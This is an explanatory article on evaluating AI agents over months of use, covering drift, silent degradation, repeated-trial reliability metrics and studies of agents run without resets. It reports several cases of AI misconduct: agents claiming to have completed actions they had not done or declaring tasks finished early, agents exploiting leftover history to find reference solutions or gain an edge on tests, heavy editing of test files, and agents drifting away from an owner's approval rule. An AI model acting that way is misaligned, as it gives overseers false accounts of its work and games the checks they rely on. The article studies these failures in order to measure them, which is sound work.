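# Evaluating AI agents over time: drift, silent degradation and performance on repeated tasks

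## What can change in an AI agent after it is put to work?

Evaluating an AI agent over time means measuring how its behaviour and results change over successive tasks. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop until it finishes a task. Companies now leave such agents running for weeks or months, while most published test scores come from agents that start every task fresh. A score from the first day may no longer describe the agent in its tenth week. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the basic question as "Does the system continue to work as intended?" It lists the difficulty of detecting drift and the cost of tracking a system for a long time among the obstacles to answering that question.

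Suppose a small building firm uses an agent to file its invoices. Every Friday the agent opens the firm's mailbox, enters the week's supplier invoices in a spreadsheet ledger, saves the originals in a folder and sends the owner a short report. The owner's one strict rule is that the agent must ask before entering any invoice above €2,000.

### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and that normally stay fixed afterwards. A model needs a program around it to do something like open a mailbox. Engineers call this program, together with its instructions and settings, the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the term by comparison with a horse's harness, which lets people direct the animal's strength, and defines an agent as a model plus a harness.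 *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the same definition and counts everything outside the model as part of the harness: the system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every task), the tools and their descriptions, the code that runs the loop, and settings such as the randomness of the model's output.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one harness step by step, and the invoice agent could run on the same design. The harness assembles the system prompt and connects the tools, then sends the model the conversation so far as a single text. The model replies either with a final answer, which ends the loop, or with a request to use a tool, for example to open the email from the timber merchant. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation, checks whether the conversation has grown too long, and calls the model again. One Friday's invoices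 might take sixty rounds of this loop.

The check on length exists because a model can take in only a limited amount of text per call. Developers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, or fragments of words. Windows of 200,000 and of a million tokens are both in use. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the window must contain everything relevant to the next step. Problems start well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by the developer of the Claude models, describes "context rot", in which the model recalls what is in the window less accurately as the number of tokens grows.

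When a conversation nears the context limit, many harnesses use compaction, in which the model summarises the older history and the harness replaces that history with the summary. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026) demonstrates how this can lose details, using an agent that had read eight long documents totalling about 330,000 tokens. The summary, of roughly 2,800 tokens, contained all three main facts checked but none of the three figures checked from the appendix tables. Six facts are only enough for a demonstration, but any summariser has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which details a later task will need.

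An agent's memory is a file or database outside the context window where the agent stores notes to retrieve later. The invoice agent might note that the timber merchant bills delivery separately. Such notes outlast the session, which is the stretch of work over which the harness keeps one conversation history. Everything that carries over from one task to the next (history, notes, files, changes to the mailbox or the ledger) makes up the agent's persistent state.

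### How a standard benchmark runs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of grading, usually an automatic one. To test an invoice agent, a tester would set up a clean copy of a mailbox, an empty ledger and no notes, then give the agent one batch of invoices. When the agent stops, a grading program inspects the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that the grader should not rely on the agent's own account. If an agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", the grader should check whether the database holds a reservation. An episode is one attempt at one task, from start to grade. After each episode, the tester performs a reset, wiping the conversation, files and memory so that the next task starts fresh. The score is the share of episodes that succeed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) observes that most agent benchmarks report only this figure, from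 single attempts at a fixed set of tasks.

Without the reset, leftover files can make many episodes fail from one shared cause, or help the system unfairly. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage on some internal tests by looking through the version history left by earlier attempts. Tests of whether a system can do a given task at all should therefore start from a clean environment.

Nobody resets the building firm's agent on Thursday night, so the firm wants to know how the agent behaves without resets. Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Reset* that a reset erases the state whose use or misuse determines how an agent behaves in service.

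### Five sources of change

With its weights frozen, an agent is still a changing system. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, who call the process aging, write the growth of memory as

M<sub>t+1</sub> = U(M<sub>t</sub>, H<sub>t</sub>; θ)

where M<sub>t</sub> is the memory before session t, H<sub>t</sub> is the dialogue of that session, U is the procedure that writes to memory, and θ stands for the procedure's settings, including the model that does the writing. The weights can stay the same every week while M does not, and the agent's next answer depends on both. Memory is also only part of what can change. For the invoice agent, change can come from the state it carries, the ledger it keeps editing, its adherence to instructions, the model or harness that its maker updates, and the invoices themselves.

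Notes and scripts that an agent keeps from earlier weeks save effort, but they also carry over any mistakes in them. Froger and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a script to fetch a user's contacts ten at a time and stop at 130 records. The script stayed on disk, and later tasks reused it with the limit still in place. Similarly, an invoice agent whose script reads only the week's first fifty emails will do well until a week brings sixty, when it will miss ten. Notes can also lose meaning as they are rewritten. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "semantic drift" for the loss of meaning when a system repeatedly summarises its own summaries, and "procedural drift" for a clumsy workaround becoming a fixed part of the stored procedures.

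Unlike the agent's notes, the ledger belongs to the firm and would survive if someone wiped the agent's memory. It is the work product, and each Friday's edits build on those of the Friday before. If the agent enters the timber merchant under two spellings in March, the totals per supplier are wrong from then on, and in April the agent reads those totals as data.

An agent can also gradually stop following the owner's rule to ask about large invoices, even if the rule stays unchanged in the system prompt all year, perhaps because its notes now record forty occasions on which the owner said yes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* calls this goal drift, a shift away from the original instructions that comes from biases accumulated in memory. Accuracy figures will not show it, since an agent can enter every amount correctly and still break the rule. Asking the agent is not enough either.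 *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes a "Say-Do gap", in which an agent states its commitment to a policy and then violates it under pressure.

The same paper considers an external change, in which a new model, M′, replaces the old one, M, while the rest of the agent, including its stored state, stays identical. Even if the new model performs well and the stored state is still useful to it, the agent may not behave as it did before. The maker can also change the harness without replacing the model, for example by editing the system prompt or changing when compaction starts. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, experienced this kind of decline in 2026. A firm that rents its agent may never hear of such an update.

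Finally, the work can change while the agent stays the same. A supplier switches to electronic invoices, the tax rate rises, or a job abroad brings in bills in złoty, and the agent makes more errors. Machine learning researchers have long used the term "concept drift" for a related problem, in which the data no longer match what a predictive model learned. An owner who tracks only the weekly error count cannot tell whether the invoices got harder or the agent got worse.

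The usual check is to give the agent the same tasks again at intervals. Anthropic recommends turning tasks that an agent has mastered into a regression suite, a set of tests that should nearly always pass, and running it continuously to catch drift. This can reveal a change in the model or the system prompt. But if every run starts fresh, it will miss problems in the firm's notes and ledger.

### Drift and silent degradation

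Drift, applied to agents, is a change over time in behaviour or performance on comparable tasks, for better or worse. A change in results that occurs because some invoices are now in złoty is not drift, since the tasks are no longer comparable. An agent that needs sixty rounds of its loop in January and thirty in March, with equal accuracy, has drifted, even though it has improved. Silent degradation is a decline that produces no error, refusal or other signal that a user would notice. For example, an agent may begin to skip one invoice in twenty while its Friday report still arrives on time and looks normal. An expired mailbox password does not cause silent degradation if the agent reports that it cannot log in, because the owner can then fix the problem within the hour.

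Silent failures of this kind are common because a language model can write fluently whether or not what it writes is true. Zhu and colleagues note that an agent may keep answering smoothly after the exact value that matters has disappeared from its memory. An agent's closing message, such as "all invoices filed", is also weak evidence that the work was done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated customer-service episodes from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent claimed to have completed an action that it had not completed. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. These were separate tasks on models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the results do not give a rate of decline. Using another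 language model as a checker did not help much. The best one Advani tested scored 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The fault may also lie in what the agent receives. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) looks at tools that return correctly formatted replies containing a wrong number. Agents gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time, even after a warning that the result was suspect. A short instruction that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, so a good part of the problem was that agents gave a number by default. In other cases the harness hides the fault. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system in which one code path never wrote to memory, so the store was empty from the start, and no person saw an error.

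In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) tracked a personal assistant with about forty scheduled jobs for eight weeks and documented 22 incidents in which a failure stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while the system's thousands of automated tests mostly kept passing. In one incident, an error page got into the model's input, and the model wrote a confident industry report about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened. Wu ran the system and classified its failures himself, and many of them were ordinary software faults rather than gradual declines. The durations also cover only the failures that someone eventually found.

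Users who do look for a decline often have no reference answers to check the agent's work against. Rao and colleagues list this as a barrier to monitoring, because correct labels for live work tend to be late, expensive or unavailable. In the building firm, nobody may fully compare the ledger with the invoices until the accountant does so at the end of the year.

### Long tasks and long series of tasks

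An agent can work for a long time on a single task or on one that repeats. The building firm might ask it to move ten years of accounts into new software, which is one task with thousands of steps and one result at the end, or to file invoices on fifty-two Fridays. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* studies decline within long single tasks. In both settings, context windows fill up and compaction drops details. But nearly all of the history in the migration serves one goal, whereas most of what the agent did on earlier Fridays has no bearing on this Friday's invoices, so it has to work out what to reuse, what to check again and what to ignore. An agent that repeats a task may also improve with practice, which a single task gives it little chance to do.

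A series of separate tasks, the subject here, also makes measurement easier because the tester can run the same task twice, once in its place in the series and once after a reset, and compare the results. Froger and colleagues build their method on this comparison. It doesn't work when each task starts from the product of the one before, as with successive versions of one program, because an agent that damages the program in an early task then faces a different and harder task later. The weekly ledger has features of both, since each batch of invoices is a new task that a tester could grade separately, but it goes into a spreadsheet that the agent has been editing all year.

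## What does a score from a single attempt leave out?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can file a batch of invoices correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that results varied between identical runs even with this randomness set to zero where the models allowed it. The paper points to causes such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. A benchmark that allows one attempt per task records only one of several possible outcomes. In the repeated runs of *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks succeeded at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them succeeded every time.

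### Three ways to count success

To find out how dependable an agent is, a tester gives it each task several times, with a reset after every attempt. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the agent succeeds at task i in one fresh attempt. Three measures follow, each an average over all tasks:

- average success, also called pass@1: the mean of p<sub>i</sub>
- pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds: the mean of 1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>k</sup>
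- pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed: the mean of p<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup>

Pass@k comes from programming, where a developer can generate a hundred candidate programs and keep one that passes the tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the result for the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. A customer asking for a refund has no such oracle and gets one attempt. For such tasks, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. The best agent tested, running on GPT-4o, solved about 61% of simulated retail requests on average, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

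Nobody knows p<sub>i</sub> exactly, so testers estimate it from n attempts, of which c succeed. The usual estimators are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the tester again averages over tasks. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With six successes in eight attempts and k = 5, that is 6 groups out of 56, or 10.7%. It is tempting to take the observed rate of 75% and raise it to the fifth power, which gives 23.7%. But that shortcut overstates pass^k on average, since a lucky sample raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. Chen and colleagues found a similar bias in the corresponding shortcut for pass@k.

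Suppose agent A succeeds with probability 0.8 on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest.

| | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A single attempt per task cannot distinguish an agent with an 80% chance of solving every task from one that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Their pass^5 scores, the expected share of tasks solved on all five of five attempts, are 33% and 80%. Any other agent with an average of 80% has a pass^5 between those two values.

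The building firm that hands over its invoices every Friday should care about pass^k. Agent A would get the invoices wrong on about ten Fridays a year, and nobody could tell in advance which ones, so someone would have to check them all. Agent B either can do the firm's invoices or can't, and a few trial weeks would show which. If it can't, the owner gives the job to a person and keeps the agent for other work. Agent A is the better choice only where checking takes little effort and a failed attempt does no harm. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of software requests, notes that an agent whose actions change real records "does not get free retries".

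### Where real agents fall

Most agents lie between A and B. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5%, with a pass^20 of 47.5%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, like Agent A, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. So it resembles Agent B, and most of its successes come from tasks that it almost never fails. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B was less consistent. It averaged 51.7% and solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its pass^20 was only 10.9%.

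Results in accounting are similar. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models fill in audit workpapers for invented companies. The best model passed 69.2% of single attempts, but it passed all eight attempts on 20 of the 45 workpapers (44.4%).

The ranking of models can depend on the measure. In the programming tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), 26.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's runs earned full marks, compared with 23.4% of GPT-6 Astra's. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one run on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1's overall score varied the least of any model's between runs of the benchmark, although its results on individual tasks varied the most. These chance variations offset each other across the task set, so a stable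 overall score is weak evidence that an agent is dependable.

Counting repeated attempts does not always change the ranking of models much. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on building games, found that scores were about 31 points lower when agents had to pass all five attempts than when they had to pass at least one. But ranking models by all five attempts gave an order close to the ranking by single attempts, with a correlation of 0.90. Pass@1 is often enough to tell which of two models is better, but it doesn't show how reliably the better one succeeds.

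### Consistency beyond pass and fail

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the current results of Rabanser and colleagues' study. It covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA (general research tasks) and a corrected part of τ-bench, with five runs per task. Its twelve metrics fall under four headings. Consistency measures whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness measures whether it copes with reworded instructions, altered data formats and failing tools. Predictability measures whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety measures how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

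For a task with an observed success rate p, the tracker scores the consistency of outcomes as

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent B would score 1 and Agent A 0.36. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, until outside readers spotted the error. The corrected version describes only the runs that took place, so it overstates the agent's consistency when there are few of them. Over five runs, Agent A would score about 0.49 on average rather than 0.36, because the runs in a small sample often all have the same result by luck.

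An agent that always fails counts as consistent, so this score should be reported alongside accuracy. The tracker's combined consistency score also covers the agent's sequence of actions and its use of resources. An agent with 27.6% accuracy gets 0.76 on this combined score, and the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, gets 0.77. Agents with equal success rates can also differ widely in token use. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. On GAIA, the newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The tracker's fifteen models do not yet include GPT-6 Astra or other later models, and two benchmarks with one harness each are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general.

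Rewording a task is a harder test than repeating it, and a more realistic one, since people rarely phrase a recurring request the same way every time. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) runs a task in its original form and in several altered forms of the same request, then compares the outcomes in pairs. The consistency score is the share of pairs that agree, averaged over tasks. The paper tests the hypothesis that the true score is 1, which is easy to reject because a perfectly consistent agent would never produce a disagreement. The size of the score is therefore more informative than its statistical significance. The score also needs a baseline from runs without rewording, since Agent A would agree with itself on only 68% of those pairs.

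Consistency stayed fairly high, between 0.75 and 0.90, when two older set-ups, GPT-5-mini in the Codex harness and Kimi-K2 in OpenHands, were given paraphrased or back-translated instructions. Changes to the agents' environment hurt performance more. When the researchers moved the description of a software bug from the prompt into an issue tracker that the agent had to query, Kimi-K2's accuracy fell to 25% and its consistency to 0.61. It still used much the same mix of tools, but in a different order. When another benchmark required function calls in XML instead of JSON, two common data formats, Kimi-K2's accuracy fell to 0.1% because it kept writing malformed XML. The building firm's agent could fail in a similar way if a supplier switched invoice formats, and testing it on altered tasks would give some warning.

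### Longer tasks

A March 2026 study examined how success depends on task length. The researchers sorted 396 tasks into four ranges by the time a person would need. They ran ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 episodes. Their "reliability decay curve" plots average success against task length. In the simpler harness, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones (two hours or more).

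Scores on short tasks were a poor guide to scores on longer ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored 75.8% and 74.7% on short tasks, but 34.3% and 54.5% on very long ones. The decline also varied by type of work. On a "graceful degradation score", which gives partial credit for finished subtasks, software engineering fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest ranges, while document processing only fell from 0.74 to 0.71. The "meltdown onset point" is the step at which an agent's tool calls become erratic. DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models in the study, reached this point in 19% of its very long tasks.

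The remaining metric, the "variance amplification factor", divides the variance of results on the two longer ranges by the variance on the two shorter ones. It was above 2.3 for the four strongest models and below 1.3 for the others, and the researchers took a high value as a mark of capability. But the factor adds little to the average success rates, because the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is largest when p is one half, so a model whose success rate falls from 94% to 83% must show more variance. For MiniMax M2.5, the average success rates alone imply a factor of about 2.4, close to the reported 2.6.

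Despite its name, the decay curve shows a decline from shorter tasks to longer ones, not over months of use. The researchers started every episode in a fresh workspace.

### Will better models make this unnecessary?

The gap between pass@1 and pass^k has to close as average success approaches 100%, and there is evidence that this is happening. On the 467 tasks of APIFlow-Bench, the leading models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower on pass^5 than on average success, while the small GPT-5.4-mini scored 26.3 points lower.

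Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only at the limit, and that new benchmarks get harder as models improve. Results from business and audit work support them so far: the top model lost 19 points over 20 attempts in one and 25 points over eight in the other. People also tend to give agents harder jobs once the easy ones go well. Even a high success rate can be too low for a weekly job. An agent that succeeds each week with probability 0.99, independently of other weeks, has a 95% chance of succeeding five weeks in a row but only a 59% chance of getting through a year without a failure. To reach 90% for the year, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% each week. The objection is therefore sound for a fixed set of tasks that models come to master, and we should expect pass^k to matter less there.

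It does not touch another gap, which would remain even if pass^k were perfect on the first day.

### Spread and change

Pass^k assumes that the k attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and testers work hard to meet these conditions. Li and colleagues insist that two attempts at a task share no database rows, stored tool state or side effects. The order of the attempts then carries no information, so the results show how much an agent's performance varies around its average from one starting point but cannot show whether that average changes over time.

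If the invoice agent is reset before every attempt, each attempt repeats its first Friday. Suppose its chance of success is 95% in the first week, then falls to 90%, 80%, 70% and 65% as its notes fill with mistakes. Repeated attempts with resets would put pass^5 at about 77%. The firm's real chance of five good weeks is 31%, if luck in one week has no further effect on the next. For an agent that learns from practice, the estimate can be too low. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) draws a related distinction for pass@k, between the groups of past runs that the estimator averages over and the k future attempts it is meant to predict. The past runs can stand in for the future attempts only while the agent stays the same.

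Random variation between runs can also look like a change in the agent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found that when a task's results varied, a recorded success tended to be followed by worse results on repetition and a recorded failure by better ones, while the average over all tasks hardly changed. If a tester keeps only the tasks that Agent A passed in January and runs them again in February, its score will fall from 100% to about 80%, although the agent has not changed.

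Princeton recommends repeating the whole evaluation at regular intervals to detect silent degradation. But if each round begins with a reset, the evaluation misses what a regression suite misses, as well as any loss of consistency that appears only when the agent keeps working without resets. To detect that loss, the tester has to leave the notes and the ledger in place between tasks.

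## What happens when ordinary tasks are run without a reset?

Froger and colleagues at Meta compared agents' scores with and without resets on two existing benchmarks. They ran three leading models in sessions of up to 40 tasks and left the tasks and graders unchanged.

### The same tasks in two arrangements

The first benchmark, GAIA2, tests a personal assistant on a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. In Search tasks the agent finds information, and in Execution tasks it makes changes, such as adding an appointment. Normally, every task starts with the phone in the same state. In the sequential version, the agent works through 4 to 20 tasks for one simulated user, and the conversation, the agent's memory, its files and the contents of the apps carry over from each task to the next, much as they do for the invoice agent.

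This arrangement is only fair if doing one task correctly never makes a later one impossible, for example by deleting a contact it needs. The researchers checked for such conflicts with a program and then with a review by Claude Code, which left all 160 Search tasks but only 95 of the 160 Execution tasks. They did not try to protect later tasks from the agent's own mistakes, which stay on the phone.

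The second benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, consists of reported problems, called issues, in real software projects. Froger and colleagues took up to 40 issues from each of 11 projects, 420 in total, and arranged each project's issues in the order of its history. The conversation and the agent's home directory carry over from one issue to the next, but the code does not. Before each issue, the harness loads the version of the project that the issue starts from and tells the agent it has done so. The agent therefore never builds on its own bad patch, and any change in its results must come from its conversation history and its notes. In GAIA2, a damaged phone could also be the cause.

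Each model attempted every GAIA2 task five times and every SWE-Bench Pro issue three times in each arrangement, with a context window of 200,000 tokens. The main result is the sequential gap:

sequential gap = success rate in a persistent session − success rate on the same tasks with resets

A gap of −5 points means the agent did 5 points worse without resets. Both runs use the same tasks, so a few hard tasks late in a session cannot be mistaken for a decline. However, the tasks always came in the same order, so the study cannot show how much the gap depends on task order.

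### Averages hold up better than consistency

The table gives the results as percentages, and the gaps in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives the change in pass^k, with k = 5 for GAIA2 and k = 3 for SWE-Bench Pro.

| Tasks | Model | With resets | In sequence | Sequential gap | Change in pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 Search | Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 86.2 | −1.4 ± 4.6 | −1.2 |
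| | GPT-5.4 | 90.2 | 92.1 | +1.9 ± 3.0 | +5.0 |
| | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3 | 76.0 | −5.3 ± 3.8 | −16.3 |
| GAIA2 Execution | Opus 4.6 | 83.2 | 80.2 | −3.0 ± 5.3 | −6.3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 70.9 | 68.2 | −2.7 ± 4.3 | −13.7 |
| | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 70.1 | 63.8 | −6.3 ± 7.5 | −8.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | 51.0 | 50.2 | −0.8 ± 0.9 | −4.0 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 53.8 | 53.6 | −0.2 ± 1.2 | −7.6 |
| | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4 | 44.3 | −6.1 ± 2.7 | −10.7 |

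Without resets, Opus 4.6 lost an average of 1.7 points across the three sets of tasks, GPT-5.4 lost 0.3 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9. These differences could not have been predicted from the ordinary scores. With resets, the three models scored within 3.4 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro, and DeepSeek v4 Pro almost matched GPT-5.4 on GAIA2 Execution. The interval for DeepSeek's loss on Execution includes zero, so that loss alone could be due to chance, but the model had losses of about the same size in all three sets and in two different harnesses.

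The drop in pass^k was more widespread, occurring in eight of the nine cases, while pass@k barely moved. Without resets, agents rarely lost the ability to solve a task, but they solved some tasks only most of the time that they had previously solved every time. This made them more like Agent A. It matters to a firm that has worked out which jobs it can leave to its agent, because the agent may no longer do those jobs reliably. The study gives no confidence intervals for pass^k, and some of the changes rest on few tasks. For example, GPT-5.4's drop of 13.7 points on Execution amounts to 13 tasks out of 95.

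Froger and colleagues highlight GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, where the average moved by 0.2 points and pass^3 fell by 7.6. The published figures for this case are inconsistent. If 36.9% of issues were solved in all three sequential runs and 60.2% in at least one, as reported, the average can be at most 52.4%, but the reported average is 53.6%. If the average and the 60.2% are right, pass^3 fell by about four points at most. Opus 4.6 is a safer example because its figures on the same issues are consistent. Its average fell by 0.8 points and its pass^3 by 4.0.

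### Less work on each task

Every model did less work per task when its history carried over. Output tokens fell by 20% to 60%, and model calls fell by 26% to 51%. On GAIA2 the reduction began with the second task, when the context window was still far from full, so a shortage of space cannot explain it. The agents were reacting to the presence of earlier work. Users would save less than these figures suggest, because the harness resends the growing history with every call.

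Some of the saving is reasonable, because an agent that has already fixed twenty issues in a project can find things with less searching. On SWE-Bench Pro, all three models opened 24% to 32% fewer files without resets and made their first edit sooner, with almost no loss in average performance for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its output the most, by 60%. It made broad, poorly aimed edits early on, and it changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times with resets. The models still tested their work, and GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro each spent about two calls per issue on tests with or without resets. But they skipped much of the reading they would otherwise have done before editing.

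On GAIA2 the agents saved effort by writing small Python programs to process the phone's data, including the one that stops fetching contacts at 130 records. One agent running on Opus 4.6 wrote a better version, which continues until it has as many contacts as the phone reports. Across 1,574 sequential runs that used programs of this general kind, runs succeeded 77.2% of the time when the program had a fixed limit and 86.7% of the time when it checked for completeness. This comparison is observational and pools all models and tasks, so part of the difference may arise because fixed limits were more common with weaker models or on harder tasks.

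Agents working through a series of tasks sometimes declare a later task done after taking one action or none. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on series of two to four desktop computer tasks. This behavior accounted for 15% of the failures examined when the tasks came one at a time, and 1% when the agent received them all in a single prompt. Many of the cases came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which it accounted for 30% of failures in the one-at-a-time runs. Another language model assigned the causes from excerpts of the logs, so the percentages are approximate.

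An agent can also carry over information it should never have found. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a set-up fault left the projects' hidden history readable. Agents discovered in the early tasks that this history contained the reference solutions, and by the third task they succeeded 100% of the time. They never did this in runs with resets, because each reset erased the discovery. A rising score in a persistent session therefore needs as much scrutiny as a falling one.

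Newer models than the ones in these experiments still have trouble with outdated information. *SWE-Shift* (2026) changes a programming agent's workspace while it is working. In one group of tasks, these changes make the agent's evidence outdated, and it has to gather new evidence before it edits anything or declares the work complete. All 17 systems tested scored zero on this group, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Strict grading may partly explain these scores. The changes also happen within a task rather than between tasks.

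### Would a different context window help?

Compaction might be to blame, since each summary of the history loses details. If so, a larger window should help, so Froger and colleagues repeated the SWE-Bench Pro sequences with a window of a million tokens, which could hold nearly the whole history. The harness then summarised GPT-5.4's history at most once per project, compared with about seven times with the 200,000-token window.

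Every model scored lower without resets than with them. GPT-5.4 dropped 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 dropped 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro dropped 15.1. The agents also cut their effort more than they did with resets, especially towards the end of each project. Lost details therefore cannot be the main cause of the gap on these tasks, because the models did worse when they kept the details.

The opposite remedy is to summarise earlier to keep the history short. The researchers tried this on GAIA2 with a 32,000-token context window. Scores with resets fell by 2 to 12 points because the agent filled the window within single tasks. When the models ran the tasks in sequence without resets, two of the three produced more output than they did with resets, because they worked out again what the summaries had dropped.

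The results with the small window also show that the sequential gap can shrink while performance gets worse. DeepSeek v4 Pro's gap on Execution shrank from −6.3 points to −1.7 even though its score in sequence fell from 63.8% to 56.7%, because its score with resets fell even more. Testers should therefore report both scores whenever they report the gap.

A summary also removes some of the familiarity that lets an agent work quickly. In the two SWE-Bench Pro tasks just before a summary, DeepSeek v4 Pro used 29% as many tokens as it did with resets. In the two tasks just after, it used 46%, with no clear change in success. Froger and colleagues conclude that three effects compete: models reason less well over long histories, summaries lose information, and agents adapt to what they have already done. Changing the window trades one effect against another.

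They did not try both extremes on the same benchmark, and they acknowledge that they could not separate the sources of error. A failed task late in a session may be due to a damaged phone, a lossy summary, an outdated belief or lack of effort, and several of these can occur in the same run. Separating them would take experiments that change one at a time.

### Series without a matched comparison

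Other studies have run agents through series of tasks but have no score for the same tasks with resets, so their low success rates alone don't show that earlier tasks harmed later ones. In the desktop tests of Siu and colleagues, the best model, GPT 5.5, completed 31% of the 347 series when the tasks came one at a time and 15% when they came in a single prompt. In the one-at-a-time runs, it succeeded at 63% of the individual tasks. If every task had an independent 63% chance of success, about 26% of series of these lengths would succeed, so the 31% is no evidence of harm from earlier tasks. To show such harm, the researchers would have needed to run the same tasks separately, but their published score for single tasks covers a different selection. They also ran each model only once on each series in each form.

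*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer sessions. An agent wrote a small server program and then revised it over up to 100 rounds, each a single request for five changes. A run ended at the first round in which the program failed its tests. The study covered seven open-weight models, each in up to four harnesses. The best combination, GLM-5 in the Mini-SWE harness, lasted 6.2 rounds on average.

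Sobal and colleagues suspect that agents pay less attention to their instructions as the conversation grows. The average of about six rounds cannot confirm this alone, since an agent with a constant 86% chance of success in each round would last about as long. A matched run with resets cannot answer the question either, because each request builds on the agent's earlier program. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on a similar series of 20 requests, and 1,079 of 2,800 first attempts (39%) passed every request.

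Feedback made a large difference. In a harness called OpenCode, GLM-5 lasted 57.0 rounds when it received detailed test results and could retry twice, but 10.7 when it learned only that some test had failed. The harness also mattered. With detailed feedback, GLM-5 lasted only 15.1 rounds in Mini-SWE, the harness where it had done best without feedback.

Some of the failures had little to do with programming. The OpenHands harness raises an error if an agent sends the same message four times in a row. The error then stays in the session and makes every later request fail. When agents could retry up to ten times, this fault ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 runs. In a benchmark with resets, each of these errors would have caused only one task to fail.

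### Training agents without resets

Developers usually train agents on separate tasks too, so an agent may not encounter a long history of its own work until it is deployed. A small experiment with robots shows that this can hurt performance. In *MemBodied*, Pala, Majumder and colleagues (2026) built a memory for a model that controls a robot's arms and trained the model with the memory reset before each attempt. In simulation on five tasks, the model succeeded in 50.0% of attempts when the memory was reset each time, but only 36.8% when it carried over from one attempt to the next.

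Success fell most, from 40% to 18%, on a task in which the robot has to return a block to where it found it. Remembering the block's position from the previous attempt doesn't help with this task and may mislead the robot. One task improved from 22% to 28%, but with 50 attempts per condition, that is only three more successes. Pala and colleagues call the test exploratory, and it cannot show whether a robot trained with memory that carries over between attempts would learn to ignore outdated information.

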